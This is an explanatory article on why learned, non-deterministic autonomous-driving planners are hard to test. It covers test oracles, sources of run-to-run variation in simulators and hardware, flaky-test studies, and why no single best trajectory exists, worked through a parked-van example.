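# Non-deterministic learned planners and good-enough outputs in autonomous driving

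## Learned driving planners and what a test expects of them

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. Its planner works out where the car should go over the next few seconds and returns a trajectory, a path with a time or speed attached to each point. For about two decades, engineers built most planners around hand-written rules. A learned planner instead chooses the trajectory using a model trained on data, much of it recordings of people driving.

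Learned planners are hard to test by ordinary means. Many are non-deterministic, so they can give different outputs even when the input and starting state are the same as far as the tester can control. Most traffic situations also allow more than one acceptable manoeuvre. A tester therefore cannot check the planner's output against a single correct trajectory and must instead judge whether it is good enough.

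### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the older, modular design as a chain. Cameras, radar, laser scanners and satellite positioning collect raw data. Localisation software combines those data with a stored map to determine the car's position. Perception software finds and classifies nearby objects and estimates their positions and speeds, and prediction software forecasts where they will move over the next several seconds. The planner uses the forecast to generate a trajectory. A controller turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle repeats with new sensor data.

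A driving system is modular if engineers have specified what passes from one stage to the next, for instance a list of objects with their speeds. A tester can check that list between the stages. A modular system can still contain plenty of machine learning. Perception usually does, and the planner may too.

An end-to-end system replaces most of the chain with one trained model that turns sensor input into a trajectory, or directly into steering and speed commands. Training uses the error at the output to adjust every layer of the model, including those that process the raw images. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two training phases. The model first learns to reproduce what human drivers did. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for things like wider safety margins and smoother speed changes, often in simulated scenes that are too rare or dangerous to collect on the road. Neither phase includes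 a written rule for the right trajectory in a given scene, so testers later have no such rule to check the system against.

The two designs overlap. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many end-to-end systems keep internal maps, object lists and forecasts; they count as end-to-end because training shapes all of these around the final plan. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is a mixed case. Its commercial cars use a large model with end-to-end training, as Understanding AI reported in *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, but they also run a separate onboard validation layer, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025). Waymo's vice president of onboard software warned about relying on a single end-to-end system in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut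 to self-driving* (2026).

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an end-to-end driving model from NVIDIA. In each cycle, the model takes in images from several cameras and a record of the car's own recent motion. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, first writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why. A second network then produces 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), it starts from random noise and refines it into those values over several steps.

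Everything up to this point is learned, but a fixed geometric calculation then produces the trajectory. Acceleration updates the speed, speed times curvature gives the rate of turn, and speed and heading together give the next point. At 10 m/s, a curvature of 0.02 per metre turns the car by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, every second. The resulting trajectory has 64 waypoints covering 6.4 seconds, which a controller then has to follow.

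In NVIDIA's road tests, the planner took 99 milliseconds to turn images into a trajectory. A new trajectory can therefore replace the old one about ten times a second, so the car drives only the first part of each. Waymo (2026) considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and uses one only to advise a faster component that works directly from the sensors.

### A van in the lane

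One invented scene will serve for the rest of the discussion. A road has one lane in each direction. A delivery van has stopped and blocks the lane, an automated car comes up behind it, and another car is approaching in the opposite lane. Clearance here means the smallest gap between the automated car and any other vehicle during the pass. Delay means the time lost compared with driving past straight away. Suppose that the planner can produce any of four plans:

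- **Plan A** stops behind the van, waits for the oncoming car and then passes with 1.2 m clearance. The delay is 6 seconds.
- **Plan B** slows down, lets the oncoming car through and passes without stopping. The delay is 4 seconds.
- **Plan C** passes at once with 0.4 m clearance and no delay.
- **Plan D** stops behind the van and stays there.

### The part of the test that fails

A standard software test case consists of preconditions, inputs, any actions, expected results and postconditions, according to imbus' *The software testing technical terms*, which follows an international standard. When the test runs, the tester compares the actual results with the expected ones, as explained in the *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) from ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers. This comparison determines whether the test passes. It works well for a function that converts kilometres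 to miles. If the input is 100 km, the expected result is 62.1 miles, and any other figure is a fail.

In a simulator, the tester can fix the van scene's preconditions, which are the road layout, the van's position and the automated car's starting speed. The input is a little harder to control because in a closed-loop test the car's own actions change what its sensors pick up next, but the tester can still fix how the oncoming car moves. The form doesn't work for the expected result. If the tester enters Plan A, a run that produces Plan B fails whether or not Plan B is acceptable. The failure then means only that the plan differed from a stored answer, which may or may not be a fault.

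Making the planner repeatable would not solve this, because a planner that always returned Plan B would fail every time. If the developers retrained it, the new version might switch from Plan A to Plan B without being any worse.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) define driving tests that don't compare the autopilot's motion with a stored answer. A test case *tc* consists of the starting state of the car under test and two functions of time, one for a vehicle arriving on a conflicting route and one for a vehicle in front. The autopilot's control policy *cp* responds with a motion, *cp(tc) = Q(t)*, which is safe if it avoids a collision and obeys the traffic rules. Many different motions can meet this condition. Li and colleagues generate only test cases in which some safe response exists, since nothing can be learned about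 the autopilot from a collision that no driver could have avoided.

Their notation treats the autopilot as a function that gives one motion for each test case, though they describe end-to-end autopilots as less deterministic than modular ones. For a non-deterministic autopilot, *cp(tc)* is a range of possible motions, and a single run shows only one of them.

A test oracle determines whether a test passes or fails. *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) says oracles are hard to find for AI systems partly because outputs vary and partly because specifications are missing. Missing specifications are a significant problem in driving, because a learned planner gets most of its requirements implicitly from its training data.

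### Deterministic, probabilistic, predictable, correct

People often use these four words as if they came as a package, and a good deal of confusion about testing follows from that.

A system is deterministic if the same inputs and starting state always give the same outputs and final state. Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of models, not physical systems, and that it depends on how one defines the inputs and the behaviour. Alpamayo's noise, for example, comes from a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed. In an experiment in *VLADriveBench* (2026), feeding the model's own explanation back into it with the seed fixed left the trajectory unchanged. When the seed is not fixed, the same images can lead to different trajectories. The software is the same in both cases, so whether it is deterministic depends on whether the tester treats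 the seed as an input to control.

A probabilistic planner computes with probabilities or produces them, but it can still be deterministic. For example, it might assign a probability to each of a hundred candidate trajectories and always return the most probable one. A planner's output can vary for the same input because it draws at random from the probabilities, or because of something the tester does not control, such as the order in which parallel processors finish their sums. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues blur the distinction between probabilistic and non-deterministic when they call AI-based systems "fundamentally probabilistic and therefore often" non-deterministic. Elsewhere in the same syllabus, they class networks whose weights stay fixed after training as mostly deterministic, which fits the distinction better.

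A system is predictable if someone can tell beforehand, at least roughly, what it will do. A deterministic system can still be unpredictable. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) makes this point about physical systems, and it applies equally to neural networks. For example, in *Lost in Fog*, NVIDIA researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran a frozen copy of the driving model Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, then repeated the runs with noise added to the camera images. They reset the seed before each run, so any difference had to come from the images.

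The mildest noise, which matched what an ordinary camera sensor produces, raised the average distance between the planned and recorded paths only from 2.00 m to 2.01 m. Yet in 18.8% of the scenes, the new trajectory differed from the clean-image trajectory by more than 5 m. This difference is the square root of the summed squared gaps at all 64 waypoints, so a steady shift of about 0.6 m would be enough to reach 5 m. A shift of 0.6 m is still large when a car is passing a van with little room. In 79% of the scenes that exceeded the 5 m threshold, the model's written explanation changed as well. In one example, under heavier noise, it changed from keeping a distance to the vehicle ahead to continuing in the lane.

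The average did not change, presumably because shifts towards the recorded path and shifts away from it roughly cancelled out. The test was open-loop, so the car's plan had no effect on what came next, and the results do not show how many of the shifted trajectories would have been dangerous. The planner produced exactly the same trajectory each time it was given the same image, but it was hard to predict how the trajectory would change when the image changed slightly.

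A non-deterministic planner can still be predictable and correct. For example, a planner might always stop for a red light, sometimes 0.5 m before the line and sometimes 0.9 m. Anyone can predict that the car will stop, and roughly where. If the requirement is to stop within a metre before the line, the planner is also correct on every run, because an output is correct if it meets the requirement. A planner that drives through every red light at exactly 50 km/h is deterministic and predictable, but wrong each time. Repeatability is therefore not evidence that an output is correct, though it helps engineers reproduce a failure in order to fix it.

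### Two meanings of "good enough"

An engineer who calls a planner's output good enough may mean that one trajectory meets the requirements in a particular scene, even if it isn't the best one available. A regulator or a company board more often means that the whole ADS fails rarely enough across its operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. Li and colleagues draw a similar distinction in testing, between examining hazards case by case and estimating risk statistically over a large mix of situations.

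One common criterion for the system as a whole is a positive risk balance, meaning that an ADS must do statistically better than human drivers. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes this criterion and warns that showing a system is "safe enough" takes an argument, not just a number. Waymo publishes such comparisons with human drivers. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, with between 82% and 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers in three categories of serious crash.

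An acceptable trajectory does not imply an acceptable system. If a planner mishandles one parked van in every 10,000, nearly every trajectory a tester checks will be fine, but a fleet that meets a million parked vans a year will mishandle about 100 of them. Only a guarantee covering every trajectory in every situation would rule out such errors, and testing cannot provide one because it can reveal defects but cannot prove that none remain. Even that guarantee would not cover crashes caused by a failed brake or a faulty controller.

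An acceptable failure rate also does not make every trajectory acceptable. A fleet with 82% fewer crashes still has 18% as many as the baseline, and a plan that led to one of them is not acceptable just because the average is low. Bad plans that don't cause crashes aren't counted in the crash rate at all. A planner could pass every cyclist much too closely and still have a good record for a long time, because most close passes end without contact and cyclists tend to get out of the way.

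Assessment procedures have for some years considered both how an automated driving system (ADS) performs in specific situations and how safe it is overall. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) sets out a scheme in which an ADS fails outright if it breaks a prescribed rule in a test scenario, and only systems with no such failure are assessed for overall risk. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a less mechanical process. Waymo evaluates the ADS against separate performance criteria for specific areas of driving, then uses judgement to decide how safe it is likely to be overall under the intended operating conditions.

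## Why the same test gives different results

Suppose a tester runs the van scene twice, with the same road, starting speeds and planner software, and gets Plan A once and Plan B once. Something the tester did not control differed between the runs. It may have been in the planner, the computer that runs it, the sensors or the simulator. Engineers can remove some of these causes completely and others only in simulation, but doing so usually reduces speed or realism.

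### Training

Training a learned planner involves chance. Developers usually give the network random starting weights and shuffle the recordings before each pass through them. Training adjusts the weights a little after each batch, so a different order leads to different final weights. Two models trained on the same recordings may therefore drive the van differently.

When a tester compares a planner before and after retraining, some of the change may come from the random shuffling of training data rather than from the new data. Shuffling cannot explain why a single release gives two results on the same test, because developers freeze the weights after training and copy the same file to every car.

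Developers can make training repeatable by fixing the random seeds and the data order, and using software that always adds numbers in the same order. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) reports that Jaeger and colleagues took care to make training repeatable for TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model. These measures slow training. For example, one widely used training routine for attention, the step in which a network relates parts of its input to one another, avoids a source of variation but needs 40% more arithmetic, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025).

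### Sampling on purpose

Some planners use random numbers by design. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes a path planner that generates candidate paths at random, scores them and picks the best. If the path chosen in one run is not generated in the next, the planner picks a different path even though its scoring rule has not changed.

A diffusion planner samples noise and refines it into a trajectory, much as Alpamayo's second network does. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies a robot arm whose control model also turns sampled noise into movements. Even with the same instruction and the same objects in the same places, the arm could move differently from run to run and sometimes end with a different result.

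A token-based planner builds its trajectory from a fixed list of tokens, each of which might represent a small piece of motion. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token, and the software draws one and adds it to the input for the next step. An unusual draw early on can therefore change the rest of the trajectory.

All three kinds of sampling are easy to switch off. The developer can fix the seed, start from the same noise every time or always take the most probable token. These changes add almost no computing time, but they can change which trajectory the planner returns. Suppose a token planner gives "slow down" a probability of 0.6 and "keep going" 0.4. After "slow down", two continuations are equally likely, so each complete plan has a probability of 0.3. After "keep going", one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that plan has a probability of 0.36. Taking the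 most probable token at each step returns one of the "slow down" plans, even though the "keep going" plan is more likely.

Osikowicz and colleagues write that fixing random seeds easily controls non-deterministic behaviour in an ADS. Koopman and Wagner accept that careful control of the random numbers may reproduce a planner's behaviour when engineers test it alone, but say that repeatability can be essentially impossible in a complete system because such systems are so sensitive to their starting conditions.

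A seed fixes the list of random numbers but not which planning cycle uses which number. If the computer skips one cycle in the second run, every later cycle draws different numbers than it did in the first. Engineers can avoid this by setting a new seed for each cycle, calculated from the cycle's place in the scenario, though the seed still controls only the random draws.

### The order of the sums

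Computers round. In single precision, a common format that uses 32 bits per number, a number carries about seven significant decimal digits. Near 10^8, the numbers that the format can represent lie 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10^8 gives 10^8 again. The order of a sum then decides its result:

- (1 + 10^8) − 10^8 = 0
- 1 + (10^8 − 10^8) = 1

Exact arithmetic gives 1 both times. The example is extreme. In a neural network, changing the order usually affects only the last few digits. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10^−16 of the correct total of zero.

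Rounding alone does not make a program's results vary. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) points out that a rounded result has the same error every time if the program, hardware, settings and order of operations stay the same. Parallel processors can change that order, and therefore the result. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many cores, and if each core adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which cores finish first.

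Most modern neural-network software avoids this by combining the partial sums in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last bit. Yet servers that run large language models give varying answers even when they always pick the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab traced this mainly to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The software splits its sums differently for small and large batches, so one user's answer depends on how many other people are using the server.

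To measure the effect, the lab asked the language model Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the lab used new routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the new routines increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, based on this work, for other server software.

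The batch-size problem probably does not affect a car computer with a fixed workload. The computer serves only one car, so if its planner processes the same number of camera images in every cycle, the batch size never changes. Thinking Machines Lab found that a server given exactly the same set of requests returns the same outputs. That work did not test cars, so applying the finding to them is an inference, and it fails if the car's software groups jobs according to which ones are waiting. Even with a fixed batch size, results can vary because some operations add numbers in whatever order the cores finish, since a fixed order would be considerably slower.

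The planner's outputs are also exactly repeatable only with the same hardware and software versions. A developer who tests the planner in a data centre, on a different processor and with many scenes in a batch, may get slightly different trajectories from those the car would produce. Testing on the car's own type of computer, one scene at a time, removes the discrepancy but takes longer.

### Late messages

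An ADS consists of many programs that run at the same time and send each other messages. Suppose the perception software usually takes 40 milliseconds to list the objects in a camera image, and the planner starts 50 milliseconds after each image. If perception once takes 60 milliseconds, the planner has to use the list from the previous image. At ten images a second, that list is 100 milliseconds older, and an oncoming car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m in that time. The planner can therefore receive different information in two runs that use the same images.

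*Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Kounatidis et al., 2024) measured how much results vary when the same simulation is repeated. The team's software drove a simulated race car around the Monza circuit, following a trajectory recorded on a real lap at up to 267 km/h, so the planner played no part. The team ran the simulation 30 times with sensor noise and 30 times without, and recorded how far the car strayed sideways from its path.

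The results varied even without noise. Sagmeister and colleagues name two main causes. The programs ran asynchronously in ROS 2, a widely used message system for robots, so differences in computing time affected the outcome. The solver that computed the control commands was also non-deterministic. Neither cause depends on a learned planner, so replacing one with hand-written rules would not have made the runs repeatable.

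In a simulator, engineers can remove timing differences by pausing the simulated clock until every program has finished its step. One slow program then slows the whole simulation, and the test no longer shows how the car handles the late messages it will meet on the road. In the car, engineers can give each program a fixed time slot. Each slot must be long enough for the slowest case, so the processor is idle much of the time and the planner reacts a little later.

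### Sensor noise

Two photographs of a parked van from the same spot are never quite identical, because light and electronics fluctuate. Better sensors, which cost more, and averaging over several images, which takes time, reduce this noise but never remove it. So a planner on the road never gets exactly the same input twice. In NVIDIA's experiment with Alpamayo R1, ordinary camera noise shifted some trajectories considerably.

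A simulator can leave the noise out. When Sagmeister and colleagues did this, the standard deviation of their results fell by a factor of 2.8. If noise and the other causes act independently, noise accounted for about 87% of the variance (1 − 1/2.8² ≈ 0.87). A noise-free test is useful for comparing two versions of the software, but the tester learns less from it about the real car. As a compromise, the simulator can generate the noise from a seed, so that a run includes noise and can still be repeated.

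### The simulator

Many driving simulators use game engines, the software that calculates movement and draws the images in video games. A game has to run smoothly, and players don't mind if a crash looks slightly different each time. Chance and colleagues examined how this affects testing with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal Engine.

They scripted six short scenes at a T-junction with cars, pedestrians or both, and repeated each scene 1,000 times. No ADS took part, and every car and pedestrian had a fixed route, so any variation had to come from the simulator or the computer running it. For each moment in a scene, they calculated the standard deviation of each car's and pedestrian's position across the repeats. They had decided in advance to accept a standard deviation of at most 1 cm.

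The largest deviation between repeated runs was 59 cm, in a scene where a car hit a pedestrian. When two cars passed without touching, the deviation reached 3 cm, and scenes with only pedestrians repeated almost perfectly. Collisions and high processor load caused most of the deviation. In one scene, a car that had not been involved in a collision began to deviate five seconds after it. Once the researchers discarded everything after a collision and every run with processor load above 75%, the largest deviation fell to 0.98 cm.

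Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost exactly and three were off by about 10 cm or more. A tester who ran the scene only a few times would probably have called it deterministic.

Chance and colleagues suspected that results varied because the operating system switched between tasks in a different order from run to run. Giving the simulator higher priority reduced the variation on a busy computer but did not remove it, and tying the simulator to one processor core brought only a 2% improvement. Their literature review lists other possible causes, including memory errors and route searches that break ties arbitrarily. The practical remedy is to run tests on a lightly loaded computer and end them at the first collision, but this leaves computing capacity unused and gives no information about what happens after the crash.

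### From a centimetre to a different decision

A centimetre rarely matters in itself. It matters when it tips a decision, because feedback in a closed-loop test can then enlarge it.

In the van example, the automated car approaches at 5 m/s. Suppose the planner chooses Plan B, slowing down without stopping, if the oncoming car will clear the gap at least 1 second before the automated car needs to pull out. Otherwise it chooses Plan A and stops. In the first run the margin is 1.001 seconds, so the planner chooses Plan B. In the second run the automated car is 1 cm further forward, so it needs to pull out 0.002 seconds earlier. The margin is then 0.999 seconds, and the planner chooses Plan A.

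If Plan B brakes at 1 m/s² and Plan A at 2 m/s², then after one second the Plan B car has travelled 4.5 m and is moving at 4 m/s, while the Plan A car has travelled 4 m and is moving at 3 m/s. The gap between the two runs has grown from 1 cm to 49 cm. By then the planner has replanned about ten times in each run, and the cars' positions and speeds have differed more each time. The cameras record the van from different places, and an oncoming driver may react differently to the automated car. One run ends with a 4-second delay and the other with a 6-second delay.

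A learned planner has no written 1-second rule, but it still sometimes scores two manoeuvres almost equally, and a tiny change then reverses their order. Both outcomes may be acceptable in this example. But if the planner scored Plan B and Plan C almost equally, the same centimetre could determine whether the car waits or squeezes past with 0.4 m to spare.

Feedback can also shrink differences between runs. If the car is 1 cm to the left of its path, the controller steers it back, and if every nearby position leads to the same manoeuvre, the two runs end up almost the same. Large differences are therefore most likely where a small change can alter the planner's choice of manoeuvre, such as at a junction or behind a parked van.

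### 128 scenarios, ten times each

Osikowicz and colleagues tested how often such differences change the result of a driving test. They cut the 25 long routes of a standard CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each. TransFuser++ drove every scenario ten times, using a camera, a laser scanner and a speedometer. For each run, the researchers counted eight kinds of infraction, including collisions, red-light violations and running out of time.

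Two runs counted as the same behaviour if they had the same number of infractions of every kind. Of the 128 scenarios, 88 showed one behaviour in all ten runs and 40 (31.3%) showed more than one. Of those 40, 28 showed two behaviours and 12 showed three or more. Small differences in the car's path did not count, but runs with one and two red-light violations counted as different behaviours, even though a strict test would fail both. The share of scenarios that switched between pass and fail may therefore be lower than 31.3%.

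Collisions with other vehicles varied most. Across the 40 scenarios, their number had an average standard deviation of 0.30 per scenario, compared with 0.09 for running out of time and less for everything else. Collisions with pedestrians did not vary at all. The variation in vehicle collisions is a problem because they are one of the results testers most need to rely on.

One scenario took the car to a four-way junction, where it met a red car. Ten repeats produced four kinds of outcome:

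- The car crossed safely.
- Both cars blocked each other and neither could move.
- The car tried to cross and hit the red car.
- The cars blocked each other and held up traffic, and then the automated car pushed forward and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

The researchers saw slight differences between runs in the vehicles' positions as they reached the junction. They suspect that rounding in the simulator's traffic control caused these differences and that feedback enlarged them, as in the van example, but they did not trace each step. A tester who ran this scenario only once could have reported either a safe crossing or a multiple collision.

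In the scenario with the most behaviours, five, a software bug made the car drive through a street barrier in every run, and the motion looked the same each time. Only the number of collisions that CARLA reported changed, from zero to five. The researchers suspect a known fault in the collision sensor, which could record several collisions in a single frame. A tester could discover that the measurement was flaky, rather than the driving, only by watching the replays.

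Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that the simulator caused all the variation, because the planner's weights were frozen and they could control its randomness. This is plausible, especially given what Chance and colleagues had found without any planner. However, frozen weights only rule out learning between runs. The processor could still add numbers in a different order each time, and the researchers report no direct check, such as feeding the planner the same recorded sensor data twice and comparing its commands.

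When the experiment was repeated in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, with 200 scenarios run ten times each, no scenario was flaky, and the paths of all the vehicles matched exactly at every time step. This shows that a closed-loop driving test with a neural network can be fully repeatable. It does not isolate the effect of the simulator, because the driver was also different, a small three-layer network that used simple distance readings instead of camera images. The scenes also had no pedestrians or cyclists, so choosing a repeatable simulator may mean accepting a less realistic test.

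The 31.3% figure is for one planner in an older version of CARLA. Valle and colleagues cite experiments by Amini and colleagues in which a milder form of flakiness affected between 4% and 68% of driving tests, depending on the set-up.

Sometimes the main suspected cause is the driving software rather than the simulator. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021) searched for scenes in which Baidu's driving software Apollo hit a pedestrian, but they could not fully reproduce many of the collisions. They attributed this mainly to Apollo. Noisy object detection was not the reason, because the simulator gave Apollo the true positions of nearby objects. The simulator also became slower after many tests, which may have affected the timing, and they did not separate this effect from Apollo's.

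### What a fixed seed achieves

A fixed seed is most useful after something has gone wrong. If the planner chose Plan C in one run, an engineer who knows the seed can replay that run, see which scores led to that choice, change the software and check whether the same draw now leads to a better plan. This works only if the other causes of variation are also controlled, so test logs need to record software versions, hardware and message times as well as seeds.

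A shorter test may help when fixing the random seed is not enough to reproduce a failure. Valle and colleagues took failing tests of lifts and robots and removed parts one at a time, repeating the runs to see whether the failure still occurred. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because they left out events that only added random variation.

Passing a test with a fixed random seed is weaker evidence of safety than passing it with different seeds. Safe Autonomy's *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) gives the example of a car that avoids a pedestrian only because its random path planner happened to pick a clear path. With the seed fixed, the car would avoid the pedestrian in every repeat, and the test would look completely reliable.

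Suppose Plan C's 0.4 m gap is too tight for passing the van, and the planner produces Plan C for 5 out of every 100 seeds. A tester who picks one seed at random has a 95% chance of missing the problem. Running the test 1,000 times with that seed adds nothing if everything else is also fixed, because every run gives the same result. Installing the "good" seed in every car wouldn't help either. The next van will stand in a slightly different place under different light, and the same seed may produce Plan C from those images.

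## Why there is no single best trajectory to test against

Even if a planner always produced the same trajectory for the same situation, testers would have no single correct trajectory to compare it with. Competent drivers handle a parked van in different ways, and the best way depends on how they weigh delay against comfort and risk. Even when people agree on those weights, the best trajectory is hard to compute and may depend on what an oncoming driver does next. The scores that planners use to choose a trajectory also contain errors.

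### Two right answers and their average

Suppose the training data contain many recordings of a scene like this one, with the oncoming car still some way off. Half of the drivers waited behind the van, half passed it before the car arrived, and all got through safely.

Some planners learn from such recordings by regression. The model outputs one trajectory, and training minimises the squared distance between its waypoints and the driver's. Take the waypoint four seconds into the scene, and measure from the middle of the van's rear to the middle of the car's front bumper. The drivers who waited are 6 m short of the van and in line with it. The drivers who passed are 8 m beyond its rear and 3.1 m to the side. If the model outputs a sideways position *y*, its average squared error is

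½ *y*² + ½ (*y* − 3.1)²

Copying either group gives an error of 4.8. The lowest error, 2.4, comes at *y* = 1.55, halfway between the groups. At that point the car's front is 1 m past the van's rear. If the car is 1.8 m wide and the van 2 m, they overlap by 35 cm sideways, so they collide. Training minimises this error, so it favours the collision over what either group of drivers did.

More recordings would not help, because the halfway point minimises the error. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) splits the lowest achievable error into the variation within each group of demonstrations and the variation between the groups' averages. In the van example, everyone in a group drives identically, so the whole error of 2.4 comes from the gap between the groups. A real network may also learn only one group's answer.

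*VADv2* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for a car that meets an oncoming vehicle and can either yield or go first. Its planner avoids the problem by choosing from a fixed list of 4,096 whole trajectories taken from human driving. The model gives each trajectory a probability for the current scene, and the software samples one. In training, the listed trajectory nearest to the driver's is treated as correct, and an extra penalty lowers the probability of any that would hit another road user or leave the road. Waiting and passing can then both be likely, while the path through the van's corner gets almost no probability.

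Diffusion planners keep the two answers apart through their random starting noise, with one sample leading to waiting and another to passing. *MARS Policy* (2026) explains that flow matching, a closely related method, still averages in its training error, but its random starting point lets the model represent several answers. A Waymo research planner described in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) draws 128 trajectories and follows the one with the smallest average distance to the others, adjusted for progress. Because it picks one trajectory instead of blending several, it cannot create a new path between two groups.

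*Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) compared regression and diffusion models on a toy task. Each model saw a picture containing several shapes and had to name a point inside any one of them. Regression missed the nearest shape by 4.02 units on average, and three diffusion models missed by 0.61 to 0.68. In a simulated town with no prescribed route, being able to represent several answers was not enough to make a plain diffusion model drive well. It drove 52 distance units on average before the run ended, compared with 125 for the regression model and 305 for a diffusion model with some regression in its training.

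Sampling does not fully remove the bad middle path either. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on models that turn noise into actions smoothly. As the noise changes gradually from a value that gives "wait" to one that gives "pass", the output has to cross the space between the two actions, so some draws can land there. A sharper transition makes such draws rarer.

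It is unclear how often this problem arises. Datres and colleagues found little sign of several distinct answers in standard robot benchmarks, where regression remained competitive, and *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) questions whether generative robot models learn several answers on popular benchmarks at all. But those benchmarks mostly involve robot arms. On the road, yielding and going first are clearly different manoeuvres, and drivers do both. If a tester averaged many drivers' trajectories to get an expected one, the result could be a trajectory that crashes, and the test would treat it as correct.

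### How much delay is an emergency stop worth?

Plan B is quicker and smoother than Plan A because the car never stops. However, under Plan B the car is still rolling towards the oncoming lane as the other car goes by, so suppose that an emergency stop is more likely if the other driver hesitates.

| | Delay | Braking | Chance of an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 s | 2 m/s² | 1 in 1,000 |
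| Plan B | 4 s | 1 m/s² | 3 in 1,000 |

A preference cost can combine these as a weighted sum. Let each second of delay cost 1 point, each m/s² of braking 1 point and an emergency stop *W* points:

- Plan A costs 6 + 2 + 0.001*W*
- Plan B costs 4 + 1 + 0.003*W*

With *W* = 1,000, Plan A gets 9 penalty points and Plan B gets 8, so Plan B is better. With *W* = 2,000, Plan A gets 10 and Plan B gets 11, so Plan A is better. Since a point is worth one second, the first value treats avoiding one emergency stop as worth about 17 minutes of delay, and the second treats it as worth about 33. Both values are defensible, and no measurement of the road could show which is right.

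Published benchmarks have to make the same kind of choice. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the scoring formula of NAVSIM, a widely used open-loop benchmark:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC falls to zero if the trajectory causes a collision, and DAC does if it leaves the drivable area. The rest of the score is a weighted average of time to collision, comfort and progress, with weights of 5, 2 and 5. The designers chose these weights by judgement, and another team could reasonably have chosen 8, 1 and 3.

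Scoring rules can change which planner scores higher. Wang and colleagues collected published results from the CARLA simulator under two protocols. One multiplies a planner's score by 0.7 for each slow-driving infraction, while the other reports speed separately and allows more time. The planner VAD outscores the planner UniAD 39.4 to 37.7 under the first protocol but trails it 42.4 to 45.8 under the second. The figures come from different papers, so other differences in set-up may have contributed to the reversal.

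### The best plan within a tenth of a second

Even with the weights fixed, the planner still has to find the trajectory with the lowest cost. Karaman and Frazzoli (2011), in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, recall two classic results on how hard this is. Reif proved in 1979 that the piano movers' problem, a general version of motion planning, is PSPACE-hard. A fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, and nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. Canny and Reif showed in 1987 that finding the best path, rather than just any path, is hard even in basic cases, such as the shortest route for a point moving among solid blocks.

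A car has to plan around things it cannot see, such as a pedestrian behind a van. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that optimal planning with incomplete observations is PSPACE-hard, even over a limited number of steps. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can solve every case when the number of steps is unlimited.

These theorems concern the worst case. A car has far fewer ways to move than a robot with many joints, and engineers solve simplified driving problems quickly every day. The more practical difficulty is the number of combinations. *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that if a ship can pass each of *M* obstacles on either side, there are 2^*M* classes of path. An ordinary optimiser improves a path only within the class where it starts, so finding the best path overall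 takes one optimisation per class. Similarly, a car that can go before or after each of ten other road users has 1,024 classes to check. At 1 millisecond each, checking them one after another takes about a second, which is roughly ten times as long as Alpamayo's planner has.

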